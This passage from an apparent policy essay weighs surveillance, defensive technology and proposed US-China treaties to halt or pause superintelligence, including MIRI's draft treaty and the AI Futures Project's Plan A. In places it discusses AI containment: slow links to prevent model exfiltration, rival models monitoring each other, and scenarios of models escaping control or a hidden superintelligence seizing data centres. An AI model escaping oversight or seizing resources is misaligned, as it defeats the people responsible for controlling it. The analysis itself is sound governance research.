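Ćirković's fear that heavier surveillance would radicalise people applies mainly to modest programmes. If the full Panopticon made attempts a thousand times less likely to succeed, the number of people willing to try would have to grow a thousandfold to cancel the benefit. The history of repression gives no reason to expect an increase that large.

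The resentment would matter more among the officers inside the system. If even one in 100,000 of the 770,000 officers were willing, seven or eight such people would have access to the monitoring stations. Ćirković does not reject the Panopticon outright, and he accepts in a note that something like it could turn out to be necessary if humanity is unlucky. He also thinks totalitarian control would work best against harms that accumulate from many people's small actions, because intrusive surveillance would detect any prolonged or coordinated activity. Bostrom, however, thinks intensive surveillance is usually unnecessary for those harms.

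### Narrower watching

Much of the case against world government does not apply to global bodies with a single task. The IAEA inspects nuclear material in most countries, but it has no police and no power over what people read. Monitoring can also target things instead of people, as when DNA suppliers screen orders. A captured screening agency could do real damage, such as blocking legitimate research, but it could not identify everyone who attended a protest.

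Cryptography might also make broader monitoring safer. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For instance, a laboratory might show that none of its orders matched a list of dangerous sequences while keeping the orders secret. This is harder to do with video. A proof can show that a program ran correctly on some footage, but not that the program's criteria for suspicious behaviour are fair, or that the government won't change them next year.

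These narrower methods depend on some material, machine or supplier that few people use, so they would have worked badly against Bostrom's easy nukes. The Panopticon is therefore a serious option only against a weapon that anyone could make from ordinary things and that no defence could stop.

### Defence and resilience

People who dislike both unrestricted technology and universal surveillance often want to make society harder to hurt. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes speeding up technologies that favour defence and don't give central authorities more power. He quotes the description of the freedom tag as an example of the opposite approach. He objects that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He notes that research funded by several governments may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, a claim that remains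 unproven, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne.

He illustrates this with an imagined new pandemic in 2042. A day after scientists identify the virus's genetic sequence, a software update lets pocket devices detect it in the air. Most people rely on the filters and ventilation already in their buildings. About 60 per cent of them also wear a mask when a device detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak is over two months later. People share their devices' readings through methods that hide their identities, so the monitoring is extensive but tracks the virus rather than the population.

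A defence against infection can often fail and still stop an outbreak, whereas surveillance of eight billion potential attackers would have to catch nearly every one. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filters and ventilation halve that number to 1.5, other precautions have to prevent only slightly more than a third of the remaining infections for the outbreak to shrink. This approach may also be good value, since the $140 per person that the Panopticon would cost each year would buy everyone on Earth a household air purifier annually.

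Air filters would not help against a nuclear explosion, and attackers could release several pathogens in many cities at once. Tabarrok suggests that people could adapt even to nuclear weapons that were easy to make by living far apart in stronger buildings, which might save many lives but would mean giving up cities. He also argues that faster progress in general makes it more likely that an antidote to each dangerous invention will come in time. But an antidote has to reach billions of people before anyone uses the destructive technology, which may need to work only once, in one place. Even after someone has discovered both, an attacker may be ready years before the antidote has spread that widely.

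Buterin accepts that restraint has sometimes worked, as with nuclear non-proliferation, but he doesn't think restraint can last forever. Even so, he would keep one central control for emergencies, a temporary limit on the world's AI hardware.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for resilience on different grounds. They expect highly capable AI models to remain widely available, so they want defences that still work once dangerous capabilities have spread. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences and say it must become central. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) proposes a repeating three-step cycle by which society could adapt to AI, and treats the ability to carry out that cycle as the source of resilience.

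The other main thesis of Kapoor and colleagues is that people and organisations change slowly, which will limit how fast AI transforms society. The same slowness makes resilience harder to build. A hospital that takes years to adopt a useful AI tool may also take years to replace a vulnerable computer system, while an attacker can act without institutional approval. Their argument is therefore more reassuring about the benefits and disruptions that depend on institutions than about deliberate attacks. Their proposals on resilience are still a research agenda for a new organisation, so there are no results to judge yet.

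Even incomplete defences would make monitoring much easier. If they stopped 99 per cent of the attacks that monitors missed, monitors could miss one attempt in 800 instead of one in 80,000. Ordinary police forces could not meet that standard either, but they would need to improve much less, and people might not have to wear cameras around their necks.

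## A treaty to halt superintelligence

A treaty to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, could start with computer chips, much as nuclear inspectors start with uranium. Companies train the most capable models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres whose size and power use are hard to hide. Governments would therefore not have to watch everyone at first.

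The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. In November 2025 its governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which it later revised. The treaty would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. Members of the same team also wrote several of the main studies of whether governments could verify such a treaty, so many of the feasibility estimates come from people who support it.

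### What the draft would forbid

Training adjusts a model's parameters until it performs well. The draft treaty measures the scale of training in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations by a computer, and measures groups of chips against the H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
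| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of existing models with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Owner must register it and keep it in a monitored facility |
| Running existing models | Permitted |

The prohibition would go further than freezing AI at its current level. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. MIRI set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because methods keep improving. The treaty's technical body could exempt specialised work, such as medical AI or self-driving cars.

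Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Running efficiently, the cluster would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore train small models easily, but training a forbidden one would be impractical.

Member countries would have 120 days to find and register every larger cluster, and would then have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips. New chips are easier to track because their production depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Existing chips are already scattered. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with about 10,000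 H100s, is unsure about sites with 1,000, and expects sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

A fairly small hidden site could complete a large training run. At the efficiency MIRI assumes, 1,000 H100s would finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them more than three years, but 10,000 H100s could finish it in about four months.

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council on which each had a veto. A member that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the country concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the council approved unanimously. Either the United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, which is the veto problem Bernard Baruch tried to avoid in 1946. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries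 run their own intelligence efforts and letting either act alone if it finds credible evidence of a violation.

### Why training is easier to police than use

Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a leading model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. (Peter Barnett, who works at MIRI, is not the Matthew Barnett who doubts that bans can last.) The parameters of the largest open-weight models fill about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The largest cluster that the draft leaves unregistered, sixteen H100s, has 1.28 terabytes of memory, so it could hold such a model.

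It is also hard to prove that a model has been destroyed. Training normally leaves many copies on different chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages, and someone could smuggle out a copy before inspectors arrive. Inspectors could account for South Africa's uranium, but they have no comparable way to confirm that every copy of a model is gone.

With current methods, training a large model also requires chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using this difference. For example, a group of 128 chips might have fast connections to each other but only slow ones to the outside. Text could leave the group fast enough to serve customers, but the updates needed for a large training run could not. Inspectors would have to examine the cables regularly, but they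 would not need to read any code or conversations.

This method will become less reliable if companies learn to train models across distant sites that exchange little data. They are still publishing research on how to do so.

The draft lets people run existing models because in August 2025 MIRI thought those models were not obviously able to advance AI research much by themselves. That view is harder to maintain now. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. If models can find better training methods, inspectors will have to know what the models are working on as well as whether anyone is training a new one. MIRI accepts that controls on use would have to be more invasive, and gives this as a reason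 to stop before such models exist.

### How progress wears the threshold down

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP restrains only people who need more than that. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. Algorithmic progress will gradually lower that figure, as better methods reach the same capability with less computation. If the figure falls by a factor of *r* each year, 10²⁴ FLOP will be enough after log 100 ÷ log *r* years.

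| Yearly reduction in FLOP needed | Time until 10²⁴ suffices | Time until 10²² suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| Tenfold | 2 years | 4 years |
| Sixtyfold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

Once the time in the last column has passed, someone could train the dangerous model in a week on 16 H100s without telling anyone. The starting figure of 10²⁶ is an assumption, but an error in it would not change these times much. A true figure ten times higher would add about two years at threefold progress and less than seven months at sixtyfold.

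The treaty's technical body could keep lowering the limits, and in an emergency its director could lower them immediately for up to thirty days. But the permitted clusters would have to shrink as well. At threefold progress a year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years. An H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most consumer hardware, so within another year or two the treaty would have to cover ordinary gaming computers. MIRI is unsure whether governments could monitor those, and thinks it would be wrong to try.

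Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the same danger from the attacker's side. If progress is fast enough, then soon after leading models can help novices make biological weapons, novices will have enough computing power to train such models themselves.

### Why the estimates differ

Several estimates of algorithmic progress are close to the low end of the range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three, all roughly threefold or fourfold a year, including a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study.

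The sixtyfold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly the training computation needed to match an existing capability falls. For each level on a capability index, the analysis fits a line through the models that set a new record for the least training computation needed to reach it. It then averages the results, using subjective weights for the levels. On this measure, the computation needed halves every two months.

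In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, critics objected that a few unusually inefficient models made later progress look faster than it was. The reply was that some levels without those models still showed reductions of 16-fold to 26-fold a year, much less than 60-fold but far more than threefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found reductions of twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. It had few models to compare and calls the method quite unreliable.

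Algorithmic progress also depends on the size of the models being trained. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gains come from a few changes that help large models much more than small ones. The biggest was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Another study had estimated that efficiency improved 22,000-fold over ten years, but the improvement could have been as little as twentyfold for training runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP.

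A cap on the size of training runs may itself slow algorithmic progress. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every seven months between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At the slower rate, a hundredfold gain would take about seven years. But the treaty's cap is a million times higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so it would probably slow progress less.

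If someone has already trained a dangerous model when the treaty starts, others can learn from the model's methods and outputs, so the faster catch-up rates are the relevant ones. If nobody has, imitators have nothing to catch up with, and the sixtyfold figure probably exaggerates the danger. This is another reason a halt would be much easier to maintain if it began before anyone trained a dangerous model.

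### Restricting research

MIRI concludes that the treaty must restrict research as well as chips. Steady research progress would give governments some warning as it weakened the chip limits, but a sudden discovery might not. The transformer alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at a rate of threefold a year. A completely different approach to AI might need so little computing power that monitoring chips would be useless.

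The draft would prohibit or closely supervise research into better general-purpose training methods, more efficient AI chips, and training spread across unmonitored sites. Officials would set the exact boundaries, which would often be hard because a better way to train a model that reads X-rays might also improve a general-purpose one.

If such rules worked, they would gain much more time than a cap on training alone. Scher (2026) guesses in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that banning the research would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. If progress slowed tenfold, the hundredfold reduction in the example would take 42 years instead of 4.2 at the lowest rate, and 11 years instead of 1.1 at the highest. Progress might slow less than effort does, because a few very good researchers can make a large difference, but even a threefold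 slowdown would triple the treaty's useful life.

A small group that kept working would be difficult to detect. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Eight H100s is half the size of the largest cluster that owners could keep unregistered. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances needed a great deal of computing power to develop and validate. A secret laboratory might therefore have many promising ideas but no way to test which ones work at scale.

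Scher's study, published in June 2026, lists 28 ways to verify or support restrictions on research. Five of them, such as educating researchers about the rules, could make rivals more confident but are not really verification. The most useful of the 28 fall into two groups.

The first group is for finding secret projects, and governments could use much of it now. They could protect and pay whistleblowers, interview researchers, and spy on likely violators. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For AI, Scher suggests also offering asylum to informants and their families. Companies could also have several employees sign statements that no forbidden work was under way. This would cost little, but it would not stop a competent cheat.

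The second group is for monitoring known companies and data centres, and most of it is less ready. An AI model could read a company's code and report only possible violations, so inspectors would not see its commercial secrets. But inspectors would have to be sure that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody could trick the model. Reviewing the code used for training on monitored chips would be especially valuable, because it would keep a secret laboratory from testing its ideas on someone else's large cluster, but chip monitoring still needs a lot of development.

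Other assessments also find that the simplest methods are the most ready. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate the technology for tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and protecting whistleblowers as highly ready. They give low readiness ratings to chips that could prove their location or report what they were computing. Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that most of the methods they studied needed years of work, but that inspectors with enough physical access could often substitute for them. A treaty signed soon would therefore need many foreign inspectors inside data centres, and Coe and Vaynman argue that states resist this kind of access most.

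Scher thinks the hardest problem is a secret data centre. At present such a project would also need experts, and there are few enough of them to watch. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds may be critical to the most advanced models. Once AI can do the research, a secret project will need chips but hardly any people, so there will be fewer potential whistleblowers and fewer scientists whose absence intelligence agencies could notice. Even the Soviet biological weapons programme, with its huge staff, stayed hidden for years before a defector exposed it.

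### The closing window

Governments that do not want a halt today may want one later. In an August 2026 paper, Peter Barnett describes 15 developments, in four groups, that could make a halt impossible by then, and rates how reversible each would be.

| Group | Developments | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments cannot track existing chips or new ones | Difficult to reverse |
| | Chip owners evade monitoring | Reversible |
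| Training thresholds | Methods improve, or a new approach to AI appears | Almost impossible to reverse |
| | Training spreads across small sites, or research restrictions fail | Difficult to reverse |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops one, releases one, or releases one that can survive and spread by itself | Almost impossible to reverse |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, or world politics changes | Difficult to reverse |
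| | AI companies gain influence, states refuse inspection, or enforcement is too weak | Reversible |

The developments he considers almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or software. Governments can buy back chips or change their minds about inspectors, but they cannot make researchers forget a better method or recall a model from everyone who has downloaded it. The categories affect one another. For instance, a more efficient training method becomes more dangerous when governments lose track of chips, because more people can use it in secret.

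Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell whether a model could start developing dangerous successors. Governments might recognise the point only after passing it, so he concludes that they should act early instead of waiting for a clear signal.

That conclusion is stronger for some measures than for others. If the threshold is invisible, governments also can't know that they haven't already passed it, and the same argument for acting immediately would apply in any year. That argument can't by itself justify a halt that might last decades. But Barnett also recommends much less burdensome steps, such as tracking chips, encouraging small users to rent computing power instead of buying it, and requiring companies to report what their models can do. These would help governments that wanted only to slow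 or steer AI, and would do little harm if a halt never proved necessary.

### Intrusion and lost benefits

Some critics think the controls would be more dangerous than the technology. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay by thedavidsj on controls over computing in general, argues that whoever controlled the world's supply of AI chips would hold enormous power and might use it to create a permanent authoritarian society. The danger would be greater if democracies were already weakening.

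The essay also rejects the comparison between AI chips and uranium. Inspectors can verify that a power station uses uranium only to generate electricity without monitoring the people who use that electricity. AI chips have so many uses that strictly controlling them would intrude on people and industries everywhere. The essay's author helped advise the US government on chip export controls and spent months looking for a technical way to block only the excessively risky uses while protecting the privacy and freedom of nearly everyone else. According to the essay, no such method is known, and probably none exists.

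Slow connections between groups of chips separate training from use, but they do not separate dangerous uses from harmless ones, so they do not refute this objection. They are enough for the treaty only while the models people can run are not too dangerous. Once a model is too dangerous, inspectors have to examine what users ask it to do, and the objection applies in full. Even under the draft as written, officials could demand all the code and data for a moderately large training run, including medical records or trade secrets, although they would have to examine them under supervision and could not take copies.

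MIRI replies that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. But this argument assumes that a company can make a superintelligence obey, which MIRI expects companies to fail to do. Its stronger point is that the draft targets large clusters and a small field of research and leaves home computers alone, though it could exempt them only as long as algorithmic progress stayed slow.

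The draft justifies these drawbacks on the grounds that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be intolerable. But the treaty would remove only part of that danger, and that reduction has to be weighed against the added risk of tyranny, as with Bostrom's standby monitoring system. Nobody has reliable estimates of either, so the disagreement is largely about which danger people find more plausible.

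The treaty would also deprive people of the benefits of better general-purpose models, possibly for decades. MIRI acknowledges this, along with losses for industry and financial markets and the end of the American lead in AI. People could keep using the models they have, and specialised research could continue. Some AI companies hope to use AI to solve the safety problem. If that worked, a short pause might be enough. MIRI answers that the first systems able to help might be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to rely on, and that a treaty designed to last can end early.

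### Enforcing it by force

Under the draft, members should first try sanctions, visa bans and the UN Security Council. If those failed or there was no time, a member could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat was gone. The other members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression.

This promise would not bind countries outside the treaty, and a nuclear-armed member might break the promise if foreign aircraft attacked its territory. The Executive Council would review each attack only afterwards, and the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. The evidence used to justify an attack might also be wrong, as the evidence about Iraq's weapons was in 2003, and a data centre would be harder to judge from outside than a missile site.

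MIRI replies that writing the threat of force into the treaty makes the threat clearer and so less likely to be carried out, and that having some conditions on the use of force is better than having none. Peter Barnett adds that leaders worried enough to halt their own AI development would probably be worried enough to stop others. But a government that believes superintelligence is dangerous may still doubt that a particular building contains a forbidden project, or that destroying it is worth a war.

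Force would also come too late if the violator had already finished training, since bombing the chips would not destroy any copies of the model kept elsewhere. The draft allows existing AI chips to stay in use, so a country that broke the rules openly might need little time to build a forbidden model. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more, but people would lose today's AI services. Gan's model of a shrinking response window applies here too, since the time to respond falls as permitted computing power grows.

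A member could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters. Others could still attack it if it resumed forbidden work. MIRI acknowledges that North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear treaty shows how hard these terms would be to enforce. It suggests that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, but does not include this in the draft.

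### Political support in December 2026

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the treaty soon. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. MIRI's staged plan would begin with joint American and Chinese promises about how they use AI, limited sharing of information, and research into verification. Limits on training would come only after the two countries had tested ways to verify compliance.

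International proposals in late 2026 are closer to those early steps than to a halt. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Such a framework could include limits on training, or it could consist only of testing and reporting.

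Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) lists France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the signatories. The United States and China, the two countries that would have to run MIRI's treaty, did not sign.

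American policy has been inconsistent. In September President Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In October he created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). By early November he did not mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

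A treaty binding both countries could in principle satisfy the condition about China, since neither would fall behind if both stopped. But each would first have to believe that the other had stopped, so each would have to let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

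## A pause designed to end

MIRI's draft treaty has no end date. The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit that forecasts AI development, proposes a similar agreement between the United States and China but plans from the start to lift it. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July 2026, describes year by year how the two countries could delay superintelligence until 2040. The team's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. The team expects superintelligence in about 2030 if the two governments don't act.

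### How Plan A would work

The agreement begins in 2029. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the material, explains its main steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that each side can audit. Equipment to check what the chips are doing would take another year or two to develop.

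Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba keep training models in these centres, but no model may exceed a shared capability ceiling. The two countries raise the ceiling together until 2035, when models match the top human experts. The countries then pause development for five years, while people use huge numbers of these models to work out how to make stronger AI safe. Development restarts in 2040, once AI systems have taken over a few functions such as the final say on nuclear launches.

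The pause doesn't require anyone to trust the models. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and models from other companies and countries monitor for suspicious behaviour. One reader objected that millions of expert-level models would escape human control within a few years under any rules. The team answers that if its safeguards can't contain models of that level, the pause should start at a lower level of capability.

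Companies would have to publish their training methods, though not their models' parameters. Outsiders could then check whether the methods were safe, and firms would have less reason to pay for discoveries that rivals could copy. Progress would come mostly from additional chips, which inspectors can count. But people running a secret project could read the published methods too, and one member of the team has since accepted that most of the slowdown in research would have to come from regulation.

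Another danger is that companies could quickly turn the additional chips to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. *Additional research for Plan A* credits this concern to the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls the chips "dry tinder". Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the plan's remedy is to make progress reversible. Each country would hold switches that could disable the computing power the other had built under the deal. Some new data centres would also be built in Mongolia and Canada, where a rival could destroy them.

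A critic argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that neither government would put so much of its economy at the other's mercy without rules for settling disputes. In the scenario, a 2031 disagreement over a new training method leads the American president and Xi Jinping to threaten each other until both agree to ban it. The critic adds that radar can show that missiles are in the air, while judging whether an AI project has become dangerous would depend on experts who often disagree. A country might also use its switches in an unrelated quarrel. The team replied that even an agreement without such rules would be better than the present race, and invited proposals for a better structure. The plan's transparency would probably be an improvement even without such rules, but the switches add a new danger, so they need rules more than the rest of the plan does.

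The two countries would also have to agree on who keeps the lead. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by giving Chinese firms access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. The Plan A team expects China to accept because it is losing the race. If so, the deal depends on American leaders giving up an advantage when it seems most valuable.

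### The chips that inspectors miss

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, since most are in enormous data centres and many of the others can be traced through sales records. For the worst case, it assumes that a government has kept all of the remaining 1.5 per cent and is using them to build the most dangerous AI it can. According to Alexander, the team calculated that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

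In *AI 2040*, a secret Chinese project reaches superintelligence only in about 2044, although an open race would have got there by 2031. This puzzled a reader, and a member of the team answered in the discussion of the scenario that progress depends mainly on computing power. The secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them doing AI research.

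The estimate depends heavily on how much computing power affects the speed of research. In the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a survey of the debate by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, a team member says a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. In Gan's model of AI agreements, quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research. On that assumption, the secret project would work about 5.5 times more slowly, so 18 months of full-speed progress would take it about eight years. If speed instead rose in proportion to computing power, the same progress would take 45 years. The estimate also depends on how many chips the search misses. On Gan's assumption, missing 3 per cent instead of 1.5 per cent would shorten a ten-year project to about seven years.

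A much more efficient training method would shorten it further. The team considers such a sudden leap unlikely, because researchers have long looked for brain-like designs without success. The hidden chips would also wear out, perhaps after about five years of heavy use, and inspectors at the factories would make them hard to replace.

The team member estimates a chance of around 10 per cent that a secret project will produce AI better than top experts before 2040 without being detected. The chance that the agreement dissolves or seriously weakens by then is "more like 50%", so by these estimates political failure is about five times as likely as successful cheating.

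The AI Futures Project concludes that a secret project would not be worth attempting. A reader of its blog replied that China could gain just by signing, because the agreement would slow the United States, and could run a secret project as well. This is a good reason to doubt that signing would prove sincerity, but it doesn't make a secret project more likely to succeed. A country that was benefiting from the slowdown could also lose that benefit if inspectors found the project.

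### Why not stop for longer

The scenario also describes Plan S, for "shutdown", in which governments stop the development of more capable AI without committing to a date for resuming. Some supporters hope this would gain more than 25 years. The team says Plan S might be better than Plan A, but gives three main reasons for preferring a shorter delay.

Treaties break down over time. Alexander cites the American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted only a few years. If Plan A has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the 11 years from 2029 to 2040, its yearly risk of failure is about 6 per cent. At that rate, an agreement would have only about a 4 per cent chance of lasting 50 years.

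Hidden work also accumulates. A secret project that needs 12 years is a small threat to an agreement that ends after 11, but a serious one to an agreement meant to last 30.

Finally, better chips and methods would weaken any limits on training, including those in MIRI's treaty, until inspectors could no longer be confident of finding violations. Alexander thinks cheap measures could slow this, but that stopping it might require authoritarian controls or slower economic growth in general.

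The third reason is the strongest, because it would apply even if both governments fully honored the agreement. The first depends on which treaties one counts. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention have both lasted more than 50 years, although the Soviet Union secretly violated the second from the beginning. A ban might also be easier to maintain than a ceiling that regulators must repeatedly raise. Regulators would refuse all new frontier training under Plan S, but under Plan A they would have to judge each time whether a stronger model was safe, while the companies that wanted to train it pressed them to approve it.

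One reader imagined how such judgements might go. An Indian company publishes too little about a new technique, and its competitors copy it before the American regulator, which has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, understands it. By the time tests suggest that the technique may make models deceptive, everybody is using it. The reader doubted that such regulation could do more than halve the speed of research.

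### Taking apart the chip industry

The same reader suggested a version of Plan S in which governments would destroy many existing AI chips, along with the most advanced chip factories, the machines that print the chips and the equipment for making those machines. They would also disperse the engineers. The reader expects that even if the agreement collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again, which would give them time to negotiate another halt.

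China's attempt to make its own printing machines somewhat supports this estimate. According to a Reuters report that another reader cites, a Chinese team that included former ASML engineers completed a prototype in 2025, after about six years of national effort. The government wants it to produce working chips by 2028. That would be nearly a decade of work, even with experienced staff and a working industry elsewhere to learn from. But several countries rebuilding in an emergency might spend far more, and they would know that the machines can work.

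The team replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project would matter more. Under Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips give little advantage, because everyone else has far more computing power and models as good as human experts. If everyone else had given up their chips, a hidden project that kept improving its methods could end up with the best AI in the world.

The reader answered that a new superintelligence would also find less to seize in such a world. Under Plan A, it could try to take over large data centres and a robot workforce. Without them, it would have to build factories and drones first. That would probably be visible, and governments that had destroyed their own chip industries would be willing to bomb the sites. This is a good reply unless the hidden AI could do great harm with very little equipment, perhaps with a pathogen.

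Time itself might help, and the reader hopes that in a century the great powers will be as friendly as France and Germany are today. Others would use the delay to raise human intelligence through genetics, so that wiser people could decide what to do about AI. Kokotajlo doubts that this could affect most people within 30 years, and points out that many very intelligent people are already racing to build superintelligence.

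A compromise would leave existing chips alone and restrict the supply of new ones. One supporter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years by itself. According to the team's own research agenda, a version that limits computing power would be easier to enforce than Plan A and would leave less computing power available to fuel rapid progress when the pause ends.

### Gan's clock

Gan built his model of a shrinking response window partly to test Plan A. In his example, the follower starts six months behind and computing power doubles every six months. The time a cheat needs to catch up then falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years.

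Each country compares four outcomes. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5, a successful breakout of its own 3.2, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6. If the leader catches the follower breaking out in time, it restarts its own programme, and both end up in the race.

Compared with cooperating, the follower therefore gains 0.7 if cheating succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. A 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a breakout would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that wanted to prevent breakouts would have to pay for much more monitoring.

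Monitoring detects cheating at a steady average rate, so keeping the chance of detection at 32 per cent requires more monitoring as the time to catch up shrinks. At the start, the required monitoring takes 0.86 from the 2.5 each country gains from restraint, leaving 1.64. After two years it takes 1.80, leaving 0.70. This is less than the country would get from racing, so it would refuse the monitoring. Monitored restraint and racing are worth the same at month 18.9.

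| Change to the example | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never begins |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 months |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 months |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It never begins |
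| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 months |

Matched safety research helps because it makes restraint more valuable without making cheating more attractive. The figure for cheaper monitoring means something different from the others. Gan's example is a three-year pause, and after month 31.8 a cheater could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart.

Plan A's pause would last 60 months. By then computing power would have grown about a thousandfold, and Gan's equations imply that a cheater could catch up in roughly one month. If monitoring cost half as much as in the example, cooperation would fail at about month 36. For cooperation to last until the restart, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth as much. Plan A would also bring both countries to the same ceiling before the pause, so the rows for similar rivals may describe it better than the first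 row does.

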